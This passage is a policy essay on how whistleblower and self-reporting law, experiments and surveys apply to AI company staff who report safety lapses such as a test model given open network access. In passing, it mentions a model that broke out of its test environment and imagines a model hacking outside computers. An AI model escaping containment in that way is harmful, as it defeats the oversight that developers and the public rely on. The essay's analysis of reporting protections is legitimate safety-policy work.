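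That is close to the argument Yowell lost, but the mining statute is a different law, which requires a worker to show that the report motivated the employer "in any part". The commissioners also found that Palo had not broken the rule. "As soon as possible" sets no fixed deadline, and they thought it reasonable to wait overnight to see whether the pain lasted. That finding defeated U.S. Steel's defence, so the ruling is better authority against stretching a vague rule than against enforcing a clear one.

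### Laws that exclude deliberate violators

American aviation and nuclear law exclude some self-reporters from protection altogether. The aviation statute that supplies the railways' rules of proof and the Energy Reorganization Act, which covers the nuclear industry, both lift the ban on retaliation against an employee who deliberately causes a violation of the relevant safety laws without direction from the employer or its agent.

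The clauses apply only to deliberate violations of legal requirements. An honest slip does not trigger them, and neither does breaking a company's own rule, unless the law requires people to follow that rule. The clauses also do not apply if the employer directed the violation, so a manager cannot order a shortcut and then dismiss the mechanic who reports it. The wording does not make clear whether setting a deadline that nobody could meet without the shortcut counts as directing the violation.

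Where a clause does apply, the worker has no claim under the statute, even if the employer admits that it wanted to punish the worker for reporting. In the railway cases, by contrast, a worker who broke a rule can still win by proving that the employer acted because of the report. The FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence even of a deliberate violation, yet the same pilot may have no remedy under the whistleblower statute if the airline retaliates. A clause that only let the employer punish the violation would deter deliberate breaches just as well, without also allowing retaliation for the report.

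The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has no equivalent exclusion. It covers people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, and three of its general rules affect a reporter who is partly at fault.

- Mistaken reports keep their protection if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. The reporter's motives don't matter.
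- Reporters are not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. The recitals would protect someone who read a colleague's files outside their normal duties, but leave hacking to national criminal law.
- A reporter who shows that they reported and then suffered harm does not have to prove a connection. The law presumes retaliation, and whoever took the action must prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

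The presumption removes the step at which Yowell lost, but it does not decide whether an employer is justified in punishing an offence that the report revealed. Under the recitals, the employer should show that its action was not linked in any way to the report, and a lawyer for someone in Yowell's position would rely on that phrase. But the directive also leaves reporters liable under ordinary law for conduct that is unrelated to reporting or was not necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who skipped a safety check did not need to skip it in order to report it, so the directive is unlikely to excuse the skip. The aviation regulation protects a European self-reporter considerably better because it bans the use of reports in disciplinary proceedings.

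### Telling a sanction from a pretext

Because most courts let employers punish misconduct that a report reveals, many cases depend on whether the misconduct was the real reason for the punishment. Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so judges have to infer it from the circumstances.

Timing is the most familiar clue to retaliation, but often a poor one. In a 2019 decision summarised by the U.S. Department of Labor, the review board saw only a weak connection between a railway worker's injury report and a reprimand four months later. The railway had reprimanded him within a week of discovering that he had skipped a physiotherapy session he was supposed to attend on paid time. But when the report itself reveals the misconduct, a quick response proves little, because an honest employer and a vindictive one will both act soon afterwards. A long gap does not rule out retaliation either. The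 U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2016) describes a railway that found a false answer about a criminal conviction on a 19-year-old job application. The board held that timing depends on all the circumstances, which may include "continuing fallout" from an injury report.

Courts learn more from how an employer treated comparable colleagues, because those colleagues come closest to the Supreme Court's hypothetical employee who made no report. In another BNSF case, a worker named Carter reported an injury, and the railway then learned that he had lied on his job application. Justia's *BNSF Railway Co. v. LABR* (2017) mentions that dishonest employees who had made no protected report had also lost their jobs. The Eighth Circuit overturned Carter's award, which had included $50,000 in punitive damages.

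But the comparison depends on whom the employer chose to investigate. BNSF did not punish a man who was standing near Koziara when the plank flew up. Posner accepted that BNSF could infer from the man's lack of injury that he had not been careless enough to warrant investigation, but the man may have been lucky. If only people who report an injury face a re-enactment, only they will be suspended for what it shows, and the employer will have no record of careless colleagues to compare them with.

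A written rule that existed before the report also helps the employer, provided the rule is specific. BNSF had announced that it would dismiss anyone who stole, whatever the value and however long they had worked there. But it also required employees to be "careful to prevent injuring themselves", a rule that almost anyone who reports an injury could seem to have broken. A manager can easily use a rule like that as an excuse to punish a reporter, and the fact that it existed before the report doesn't show how the employer normally applies it. An AI developer's general duty to "keep tests secure" would have the same problem.

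Christopher Cain's case shows how an employer can undermine a rule that it was otherwise entitled to enforce. In January 2010 Cain, a BNSF sheet-metal worker, drove a company truck into the back of a lorry and reported a skinned knuckle and a bruised knee. In April a doctor told him the crash had also injured his chest and lungs, and he filed an updated report. The events that followed, as Phillips recounts them in *BNSF Railway Company v. United States Department of Labor, Administrative Review Board* (2016), gave the court much more than a sequence of dates:

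- Two supervisors discouraged Cain from filing the update, and one told him it would not go well for him.
- On 2 June BNSF suspended him for 30 days over his driving and put him on probation for three years, backdated to the day of the crash.
- Six days later it dismissed him for failing to tell the proper manager about his medical treatment.
- Its managers then gave different reasons. The dismissal letter mentioned only the late notice, while two of them said he had accumulated too many disciplinary events.

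The backdating was especially damaging because it turned Cain's late notice into a breach of a probation that BNSF had not yet imposed when he gave the notice. The Tenth Circuit agreed with other courts that Cain could not win merely because his own report had revealed the delay, but it found the surrounding evidence sufficient. According to Justia's *BNSF Railway Co. v. Administrative Review Bd* (2016), BNSF failed to prove that it would have fired him had it learned of the delay before he filed the update. The suspension for his driving survived because the review board found that BNSF would have imposed it anyway. The crash was hard to miss, since the truck was wrecked and a police officer was at the scene.

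Who made the decision also matters. BNSF had trained managers with no part in the events hear the charges against Koziara, and an arbitration board later upheld both sanctions. Such a process is good evidence that nobody invented the charge, but its reliability depends on the information the managers receive. Koziara said his supervisor had given him permission to take the ties. Posner held that even if the supervisor was lying, BNSF was not retaliating so long as it believed him. The jurors in Murray's trial raised a similar problem when they asked who counted as "UBS". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had affected the decision because of it. That is also the better question for an AI developer, because a team leader who resents a report can influence what an impartial panel sees.

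Nobody can tell from these rulings how often employers retaliate. Some cases settle, and the public record may not explain why. The February 2012 list of decisions that includes the review board's worker-friendly railway ruling summarizes another case only as "Approval of settlement agreement". Outsiders cannot tell whether that settlement compensated a wronged worker or ended a weak claim. Workers who left quietly or never reported don't appear at all. Lawsuits also take a long time. Six years passed between Koziara's injury and his defeat on appeal, and Murray, whom UBS fired in 2012, still had no final verdict when the Supreme Court turned him away in 2025. People who persist that long probably have unusual cases, unusual determination or a union behind them. So although the decisions are a good guide to which arguments judges accept, they are a poor guide to what usually happens to someone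 who reports.

### Variants B, C and E in court

None of these American statutes was written for model tests, and the laws that do bind AI developers have their own terms. But suppose a law structured like the railway act protected the engineer's report about the network restriction.

The engineer in variant B has reported three similar slips, and the developer dismisses them for repeating the mistake. The Labor Department concedes in its brief that a worker who has not engaged in misconduct may still rely on the chain of events from report to dismissal. Much would therefore depend on whether a judge regarded an honest slip as misconduct. If so, the developer would have to prove that it would also have dismissed an engineer whose three slips it had found in the logs rather than learned of from reports. That defence would probably fail if the logs showed that two colleagues had three unreported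 slips each and were still in their jobs. If the developer has never searched the logs for anyone else's slips, it will struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence of what it would have done.

An employer does not automatically win because the worker has a poor disciplinary record. Cain was on probation, and Palo had signed a "last-chance agreement" under which she could be fired for any rule breach. Both won, in part because their employers had handled the final incident badly. In Neylon, by contrast, the worker lost. According to the Eighth Circuit, BNSF told him it had considered his discipline record when it punished him for withholding and delaying an injury report. An employer may take a bad record into account if the latest breach is real, but in variant B the record consists entirely of the engineer's own reports. Counting those against the engineer looks much more like punishment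 for reporting than counting Neylon's record did.

The engineer in variant C knowingly skipped a required check and then reported it. Most American courts would probably uphold a sanction for the skip if the developer had announced the rule beforehand and could show that it sanctioned people it caught just as severely. If colleagues caught through the logs had only been warned and the engineer was fired, the engineer would have a strong claim. But the engineer could not demand a *lighter* sanction than those colleagues received, even though the incentive models suggest that self-reporters need one. Under a clause like the one in aviation, the claim would fail, however badly the developer behaved, if the check was a legal duty rather than only company policy and no manager had told the engineer to skip it.

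In variant E, a colleague who took part in the skip reports both the skip and the engineer's attempt to hide it. The court has an unusually good comparison because the engineer broke the same rule and reported nothing. If the developer dismisses the colleague but only suspends the engineer, it will struggle to explain why the engineer, who also tried to hide the skip, deserved a lighter penalty. If it dismisses both, the colleague will probably lose a retaliation claim unless there is other evidence, such as a threat from a manager. Equal treatment satisfies the law on retaliation, even though it gives the next participant no reason to report.

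An exclusion for deliberate violators would do the most harm in E. If the law required the check, the statute would not protect the colleague, who deliberately took part in skipping it. The developer could suspend the engineer, dismiss the colleague and say openly that it was punishing disloyalty. Participants are often the only people who know about concealed conduct. The directive's approach is better for them because the employer may still punish the colleague for helping to skip the check, but must justify that sanction separately from the report.

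## What experiments and surveys show about who speaks up

The law and the incentive models both rest on guesses about how people react to leniency and the threat of retaliation. Economists have tested some of these guesses by paying students to play simple games in which they choose whether to report wrongdoing. Unlike an employer, an experimenter can count the wrongdoing that nobody reports. In these tests, smaller penalties for self-reporters and job protection for whistleblowers both increased reporting. Neither reliably reduced wrongdoing, and job protection also produced many false reports.

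### Leniency for people who report themselves

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested Kaplow and Shavell's model on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an accident, from 5 to 95 per cent, and earned more by taking less care. Students paid a $2.50 fine for an accident only if an inspection found it. The chance of an inspection was 60 per cent, so hiding an accident cost $1.50 on average. In some rounds, students could commit to reporting any accident, which carried a smaller but certain fine. Every student played under every set of rules.

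| Fine for a reported accident | Students who chose to report | Expected accidents | Share of accidents that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | none | 92 | 40% |
| $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 30% |
| $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 21% |
| $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 12% |

With a $1.50 fine, reporting cost as much on average as staying silent, and the results were close to what the model predicts. Accidents stayed level, while the share that remained hidden fell by about half. Cutting the fine to 97 cents brought in more reports, but accidents rose by more than a fifth. The same students played under both rules, so the rise cannot be due to a more careless group. The 97-cent fine left about 6 fewer accidents hidden than the $1.50 fine but caused about 20 more accidents overall, so it is the worse choice unless a hidden accident does far more harm than a known one.

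In other rounds, students had to pay 20 cents to find out whether they had caused an accident. Reporting was then worthwhile only with a bigger discount, which made people less careful. With a 97-cent fine, 94 students chose to pay and report, and accidents were about 7 per cent more common than with no reporting option. An AI developer could avoid this problem by checking network settings automatically and telling engineers about their own errors.

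Some students did not behave as the model predicts. Thirty-eight accepted a certain fine of $2.35 to avoid a gamble that cost $1.50 on average, while 63 turned down a fine of 97 cents. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that attitudes to risk explain these choices. A discount therefore seems to persuade more people as it grows, instead of persuading everyone at a single threshold.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much leniency reduces care, because its accidents hurt nobody. It may also exaggerate how many people report, because the students decided whether to report before they knew if an accident had happened, whereas an engineer can check the logs first. The design also made false reports impossible.

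Evidence from real companies is mixed. Murphy and Stranlund cite a 2005 study by Stafford, who found that the EPA's leniency policy and similar state policies improved compliance at hazardous-waste facilities. They also cite Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that the EPA policy encouraged companies to disclose violations, but that these were minor compared with those the agency's own inspectors uncovered. An AI developer with a similar policy could receive many reports of typing errors and hardly any of deliberately skipped checks.

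Leniency can work differently when several people are involved. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier tested their own model in the laboratory and found that smaller sanctions for early reporters led group members to report promptly. This supports the idea of a race to confess, which could help in variant E, where a colleague took part in skipping the check.

### Protection for reporting someone else

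For *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran a larger experiment with 648 students in Hamburg. In each round, an employer could gain money by harming a third party. An employee could report this to a prosecutor, who could pay to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. In the protected version, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report, whether it was true or false.

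Without protection, employers often retaliated even when it cost them money. They dismissed 30 per cent of their more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1 per cent of those who had not, although any replacement would be less productive.

Protection raised the reporting of real misconduct from 64 to 89 per cent among the more productive employees and from 76 to 97 per cent among the less productive. But false reports also rose, from 14 to 38 per cent in the first group and from 23 to 81 per cent in the second. The less productive employees had a motive to report falsely, because employers nearly always replaced them if they could. Prosecutors became more sceptical and investigated 65 per cent of reports, down from 93 per cent. As a result, 38 per cent of misconduct went undetected under protection, compared with 29 per cent without it, and employers misbehaved no less often.

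In two further versions, an employee gained protection only if the prosecutor investigated. One of them also required the investigation to confirm the misconduct. That extra condition cut false reports by the less productive employees from 72 to 19 per cent and hardly affected true ones. However, employees in the experiment always knew whether their employer had misbehaved, so nobody could make an honest mistake. In a workplace, the same rule would deny protection to a careful engineer who turned out to be wrong. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the rule, partly because confirmation can take years. They mention a German nurse who lost her job after a truthful report. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

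Prosecutors also remained distrustful after most of the false reports had gone. They investigated 79 per cent of reports in the stricter version, compared with 93 per cent in the original game without protection, even though reports in the stricter version were more likely to be true. A safety team that expects self-serving reports could make the same mistake and neglect good ones.

Protection was more effective when employers had no financial reason to replace their less productive employees. Misconduct by employers matched with less productive employees then fell from 50 to 32 per cent, although false reports still rose. So protection can deter misconduct, but the effect depends on what else people stand to gain or lose from a report.

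The false-report figures are a poor guide to how often employees would file false reports in a real company. In the experiment, a false report carried no penalty and made the employee impossible to dismiss, whereas most retaliation laws still let an employer dismiss a reporter for an unrelated reason. Theo Nyreröd, a researcher quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Major study busts the myth of the vengeful whistleblower*, sees no evidence that real channels attract many malicious reports and says people have few incentives to make them. The site campaigns for whistleblowers, and deliberate falsehoods can be hard to identify, but his point about incentives is sound. The Hamburg results are most useful as a warning against rules that guarantee a person's job once they file a report.

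### Rewards, public opinion and loyalty

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied employees who profit from their manager's misconduct, as AI staff with shares in their company may. They assigned 471 students in California either to represent the public or to join small firms, each with a manager and two employees. A manager could "break the law" to raise the firm's earnings at the public's expense. Employees decided in advance whether they would report this, which would cost them $2.50. In some sessions a reporter received a $5 reward, and in some the public could send the reporter a smiling or frowning face. The experimenters also varied whether the public knew that the misconduct had cost it money.

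| Conditions for the employee | Willing to report, public unaware of its loss | Willing to report, public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no public judgement | 19% | 23% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Public judgement only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and public judgement | 40% | 57% |

Each percentage comes from only about 26 employees, so small differences mean little. Rewards clearly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. When the public did not know that it had lost money, the prospect of being judged lowered the share of employees willing to report by about 16 percentage points. When the public did know, the prospect of being judged raised that share by about as much, but only when there was also a reward.

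Outsiders rarely see a containment failure, so AI staff may be like the people who expected frowns. If so, confidentiality matters more to them than to someone who reports an obvious public harm.

The experiment cannot show whether rewards reduce misconduct, because only about 8 per cent of the 103 managers broke the law, too few to compare across eight sets of conditions. Employees could not make false accusations, so the experiment also cannot show whether rewards encourage them. Butler and colleagues cite a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu that did measure deterrence. Amnesty and rewards strongly deterred one-off bribery but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. This result is discouraging for an employer that hopes to end a long-standing habit within a team.

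Fining people for staying silent may increase reporting more than rewarding them for speaking up. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared fines, rewards and simple commands to report. All three increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. This gives some support to the European rule that aviation staff must report significant events. But the fines applied to people who knew about someone else's misconduct, and an engineer whose report would also be a confession might respond very differently. The study also found that insiders harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who profited from it or were unaffected.

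But loyalty can discourage reporting. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Reuben and Stephenson in which people reported misconduct less often in groups that had formed by choice than in groups that the experimenters had assigned. Close-knit research teams may be similar, so a developer that relies on colleagues to report each other should expect the least reporting from teams whose members chose to work together.

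### What happened to real whistleblowers

Outside the laboratory, rewards also appear to increase reporting. Butler and colleagues cite research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales on fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases where they could receive a share of the recovered money under a federal law, but only 14 per cent of cases in sectors where they could not. The two groups of cases may differ in other ways, and the researchers could count only frauds that somebody had discovered.

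Mechtenberg and colleagues cite studies in which between 6 and 38 per cent of whistleblowers suffered retaliation. They also note that the US Labor Department's workplace safety agency, which handles many retaliation complaints, decided 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56 per cent of them. Some of the dismissed complaints will have been groundless, but others may have failed because workers could not prove they were punished for reporting.

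AI staff can lose much more than a salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case doesn't show how often people in his position stay silent, because former employees who signed such promises are much less likely to appear in a news story.

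### Why better teams can record more errors

Hospital research shows that the number of recorded errors can be a misleading way to judge a team. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studied teamwork, compared drug errors across hospital nursing teams and expected the better-led teams to make fewer. Instead, those teams had more errors on record. She attributed this to their members being more willing to admit and discuss errors. She later developed the idea of psychological safety, a shared belief within a team that people can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being humiliated or punished.

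Suppose one AI team makes 20 errors in a quarter and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports 6. A company that gives bonuses for low incident counts will reward the second team, and the first will soon learn to report less. Companies should therefore not judge a team's performance by how many incidents it reports. A high count does not prove that a team is well led either, so the company still needs an independent record, such as its test logs.

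Edmondson compared existing teams without randomly assigning their leaders, so her findings cannot isolate what the better leaders did differently. They may have been lenient about slips, strict about recklessness, good at explaining decisions, or all of these. Psychological safety concerns how people are treated when they admit mistakes, so it does not require an employer to tolerate somebody who knowingly endangers others.

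Many hospitals measure fear of blame with a survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which asks staff whether their unit holds mistakes against them. The answers can show that staff on a ward are afraid, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about reporting. People's answers may not match what they do, which is also a problem when physicians are asked whether legal protection would make them report more. And a nurse who says the unit holds mistakes against people may be thinking of a colleague punished for an honest slip or of one disciplined for recklessness, so the answer does not show which kind of discipline causes the fear.

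The main laboratory experiments do not settle that question either, because none of them had people watch a reckless colleague being punished and then decide whether to report an honest error of their own. In the closest one, by Murphy and Stranlund, students chose an accident risk about 2 percentage points lower after a round in which they had been fined. This suggests that sanctions make the people who receive them slightly more careful, but it does not show what their colleagues do.

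Sanctioning repeated unsafe conduct could plausibly encourage or discourage reporting. Reason argued that staff lose confidence in a disciplinary system when known rule-breakers go unpunished, so a fair sanction could encourage honest people to speak up. But colleagues rarely see the whole case. If they know only that an engineer filed a report on Monday and lost their job on Friday, they will probably conclude that reporting is dangerous, even if the engineer had ignored three warnings. The effect may therefore depend largely on whether the employer can explain the sanction without exposing confidential reports.

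### What AI staff have told interviewers

Surveys of AI company staff do not yet provide a reliable estimate of how many employees know about their reporting channels, trust them or fear retaliation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. However, a person who stays quiet in a meeting might still raise the matter privately. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the few companies that train the most advanced models.

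*Call on AI companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees. One did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using the official channels. The Hamburg experiment leaves out this fear, because its employers could only dismiss people. Indirect retaliation is also hard to prove in court. But the appeal supports a campaign, and a few quotations cannot show how widespread such views are.

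The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports a similar finding, that engineers recognise ethical risks but workplace culture stops them from acting. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

Coventry University and AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, run the most relevant survey. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover obstacles to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff can use. All of them are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To exclude outsiders, AIWI recruits through selected routes, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks for suspicious response patterns. AIWI plans to publish a report.

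These checks may keep out impostors, but they can't make the respondents representative. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees fear retaliation. If 10 per cent of the fearful employees and 2 per cent of the others answer a survey, 20 of the 36 respondents will be fearful, or 56 per cent. If fear instead keeps people away, and 1 per cent of the fearful and 5 per cent of the others answer, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. The true share is 20 per cent in both cases. Fearful staff may have good reason to avoid the survey, and its privacy page could add to their doubts. The page says there is "no metadata collection", but also that the organisers monitor metadata on how people complete the questions.

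Other recent accounts have the same weakness. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, the non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and has published 12. Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. The article also mentions an AI Impacts survey about the risks of AI, which received 1,489 responses from only about a tenth of the people contacted.

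For *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), the Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and publicly criticised AI companies. Staff had been discussing the same concerns in private group chats, and some were urging senior executives to pause development. So employees who say nothing in public may still be raising concerns inside their company. But joining many colleagues in asking for a pause may be easier than admitting to having skipped a safety check.

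### How far students and nurses resemble AI researchers

The students in these experiments faced small losses. Reporting cost an employee in the Butler experiment $2.50, out of average earnings of about $29. An AI researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million in equity has an expected loss of $200,000, before counting salary or reputation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's contracts let it dismiss most staff at will, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. A reward would have to be very large to persuade someone in that position.

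Owning shares also gives staff a reason to worry about how a report will affect the company. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and news of a serious safety incident could lower the share price. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and others in which profit-sharing encouraged employees to report colleagues who were shirking. Shirking reduces profits, but a safety report may delay a profitable product, so owning shares could discourage safety reports at an AI developer. The effect depends partly on when staff can sell, because someone who must hold shares for years has a stronger interest in finding a dangerous fault early than someone who can sell next month.

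Nurses are closer to AI engineers in some respects. They work in teams, depend on their managers' goodwill and often report errors they helped to cause. But a nurse can usually see the patient an error might hurt, while an engineer may find it hard to say who would have been harmed if a model had reached the internet. Nurses also follow procedures their profession has tested over many years, and they rarely own a valuable stake in the hospital.

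The laboratory results are probably a better guide to the direction of these effects among AI staff than to their size. Lighter sanctions and confidentiality should make staff more willing to report, and a complete pardon could make some of them less careful, but the percentages are much less useful for setting policy.

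## What laws, contracts and company policies promise AI staff who report

Most rules that now apply to AI staff only ban retaliation, so an employer may still use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. No whistleblower law that covers AI staff waives the sanction for an honest mistake, nor does OpenAI's published policy. The rules differ in who they cover and what a person may report, and these differences can determine whether an engineer has any protection.

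### Who the laws cover and what staff may report

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Kodama and Chen (2026) quote the law's whistleblower section in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the model-evaluation organisation METR. They read that section alongside section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report illegal conduct.

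The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive extends to the AI Act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that staff with contracts under EU law would be able to enforce that protection from August 2026. British staff rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which has no provisions specific to AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still a bill in the U.S. Senate, would be the first American federal law written for AI staff.

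| | California | European Union | United Kingdom | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | SB 53: employees who assess or manage risk. Labor Code: all employees | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Workers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | SB 53: danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Labor Code: any breach of the law | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses |
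| To whom | Authorities, supervisors, and colleagues who can investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | The employer or a regulator; the public in limited cases | Regulators, police, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who can act |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest | Reasonable belief |
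| Remedy | Lawsuit, with legal fees for a worker who wins | Set by each member state; the employer must justify its action | Claim in an employment tribunal | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Reporter who was at fault | No special rule | Still liable for conduct that was not necessary for the report | No special rule | No special rule |

SB 53 may not protect an engineer who only maintains the test network, because its whistleblower section is limited to people whose job includes assessing or managing risk. It also sets a high threshold for reports of danger. Sayidali and colleagues summarise a "catastrophic" risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They prefer the federal bill's lower standard, which makes sense for near misses because one wrong setting will seldom give an engineer reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

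California staff can sometimes avoid this threshold by reporting a breach of the law instead. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to comply with its framework. Breaking a commitment in the framework therefore breaches state law, and any employee in California may report that breach under the Labor Code.

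If a developer's framework states that new models have no internet access during testing, a report that one model had access for an hour describes a breach of the law, even if the model sent nothing out. The same report may have no protection if the framework mentions only "appropriate" isolation. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so each developer partly decides how far the law protects its own staff.

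Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also give their risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. That duty should make it harder for managers to ignore a report, though it doesn't oblige them to agree with it. Smaller developers that train equally large models must obey the ban on retaliation but don't have to provide the anonymous channel.

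The European directive covers many more people, but their reports must still concern a breach of EU law, and it may be unclear whether one wrong setting breaches the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, partly addresses this problem. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign.

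The code counts "negative evaluations" as retaliation, which matters because a poor review in this industry can mean losing a bonus or a promotion. But this commitment covers only information given to the authorities. An engineer who tells a manager about the wrong setting, as most safety teams would want, would need protection from another source.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which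 Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds protection for contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless both chambers act first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could well return.

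Sayidali and colleagues value the bill mainly because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body that a model could break out of its test environment, as one model did before the Hugging Face incident. Existing law might not have protected that employee, because most American whistleblower laws for private-sector workers cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

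The bill covers some near misses more clearly than others. It protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, but a team that corrects a wrong setting within minutes has responded appropriately. The engineer who reports that setting would need another ground, possibly the bill's protection for reports of security lapses that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology. An open connection might let an outsider copy the model, so the report could qualify without proof of danger to the public. Neither ground would clearly apply if the engineer had mistakenly given a well-secured model a harmful tool and removed it at once.

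The U.S. Senate bill would still protect a reporter who broke a rule on purpose. It borrows the aviation statute's subsection on procedure and proof, but not the separate subsection that excludes deliberate violators. The bill does require the act of providing information to be lawful, which could exclude someone who commits a crime to obtain or pass on documents but should not exclude someone whose earlier conduct was wrong. The colleague in variant E, who helped skip a safety check and then reported it, would therefore have a claim if the employer retaliated. The employer could still punish the colleague for skipping the check if it proved that it would have done so without the report.

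Workers would have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under the aviation statute's procedure, before they could sue. Legal 500 describes a six-year limit for claims, but that limit applies to lawsuits, so the description could mislead a worker who has just lost their job. The bill's double back pay may also be less generous to AI staff than it appears, because much of what they stand to lose is equity. A court could award lost equity as damages, but the bill does not mention it.

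Other federal proposals could weaken the protection that California staff have. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, contains its own whistleblower protections, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it would freeze state AI laws for three years. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants to let more protective state laws stand. If Congress cancelled the duty to follow a published framework, breaking the framework would no longer be illegal in California. Staff who reported a breach could lose the Labor Code's protection, even if Congress left every whistleblower law in place.

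States have also had trouble adding their own protections. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House publicly opposed it.

### New York's appeal for complaints

In 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists laws she could use to act on these complaints, including the state's data-security law, a federal law against hacking and, from 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

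The portal gives staff a place to report, but any protection from retaliation has to come from other laws. New York's are fairly good. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception.

Reporting to the Attorney General may discourage engineers from admitting their own mistakes, because the office's main job in this area is to take companies to court. NASA, by contrast, can't penalise the pilots who write to it. An engineer who admits to leaving a network open may worry about becoming a witness in a case against their employer, or even a defendant if the model broke into somebody else's computers. The office may have no interest in pursuing individual engineers, but it would have to say so clearly before many of them came forward. The portal is better suited to bystanders, such as the colleague in variant D.

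### Contracts that forbid criticism

Contracts can keep staff quiet even where the law would protect them. A confidentiality clause restricts what information a person may reveal, while a non-disparagement clause bars criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and uses no secret information. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause at OpenAI in 2024.

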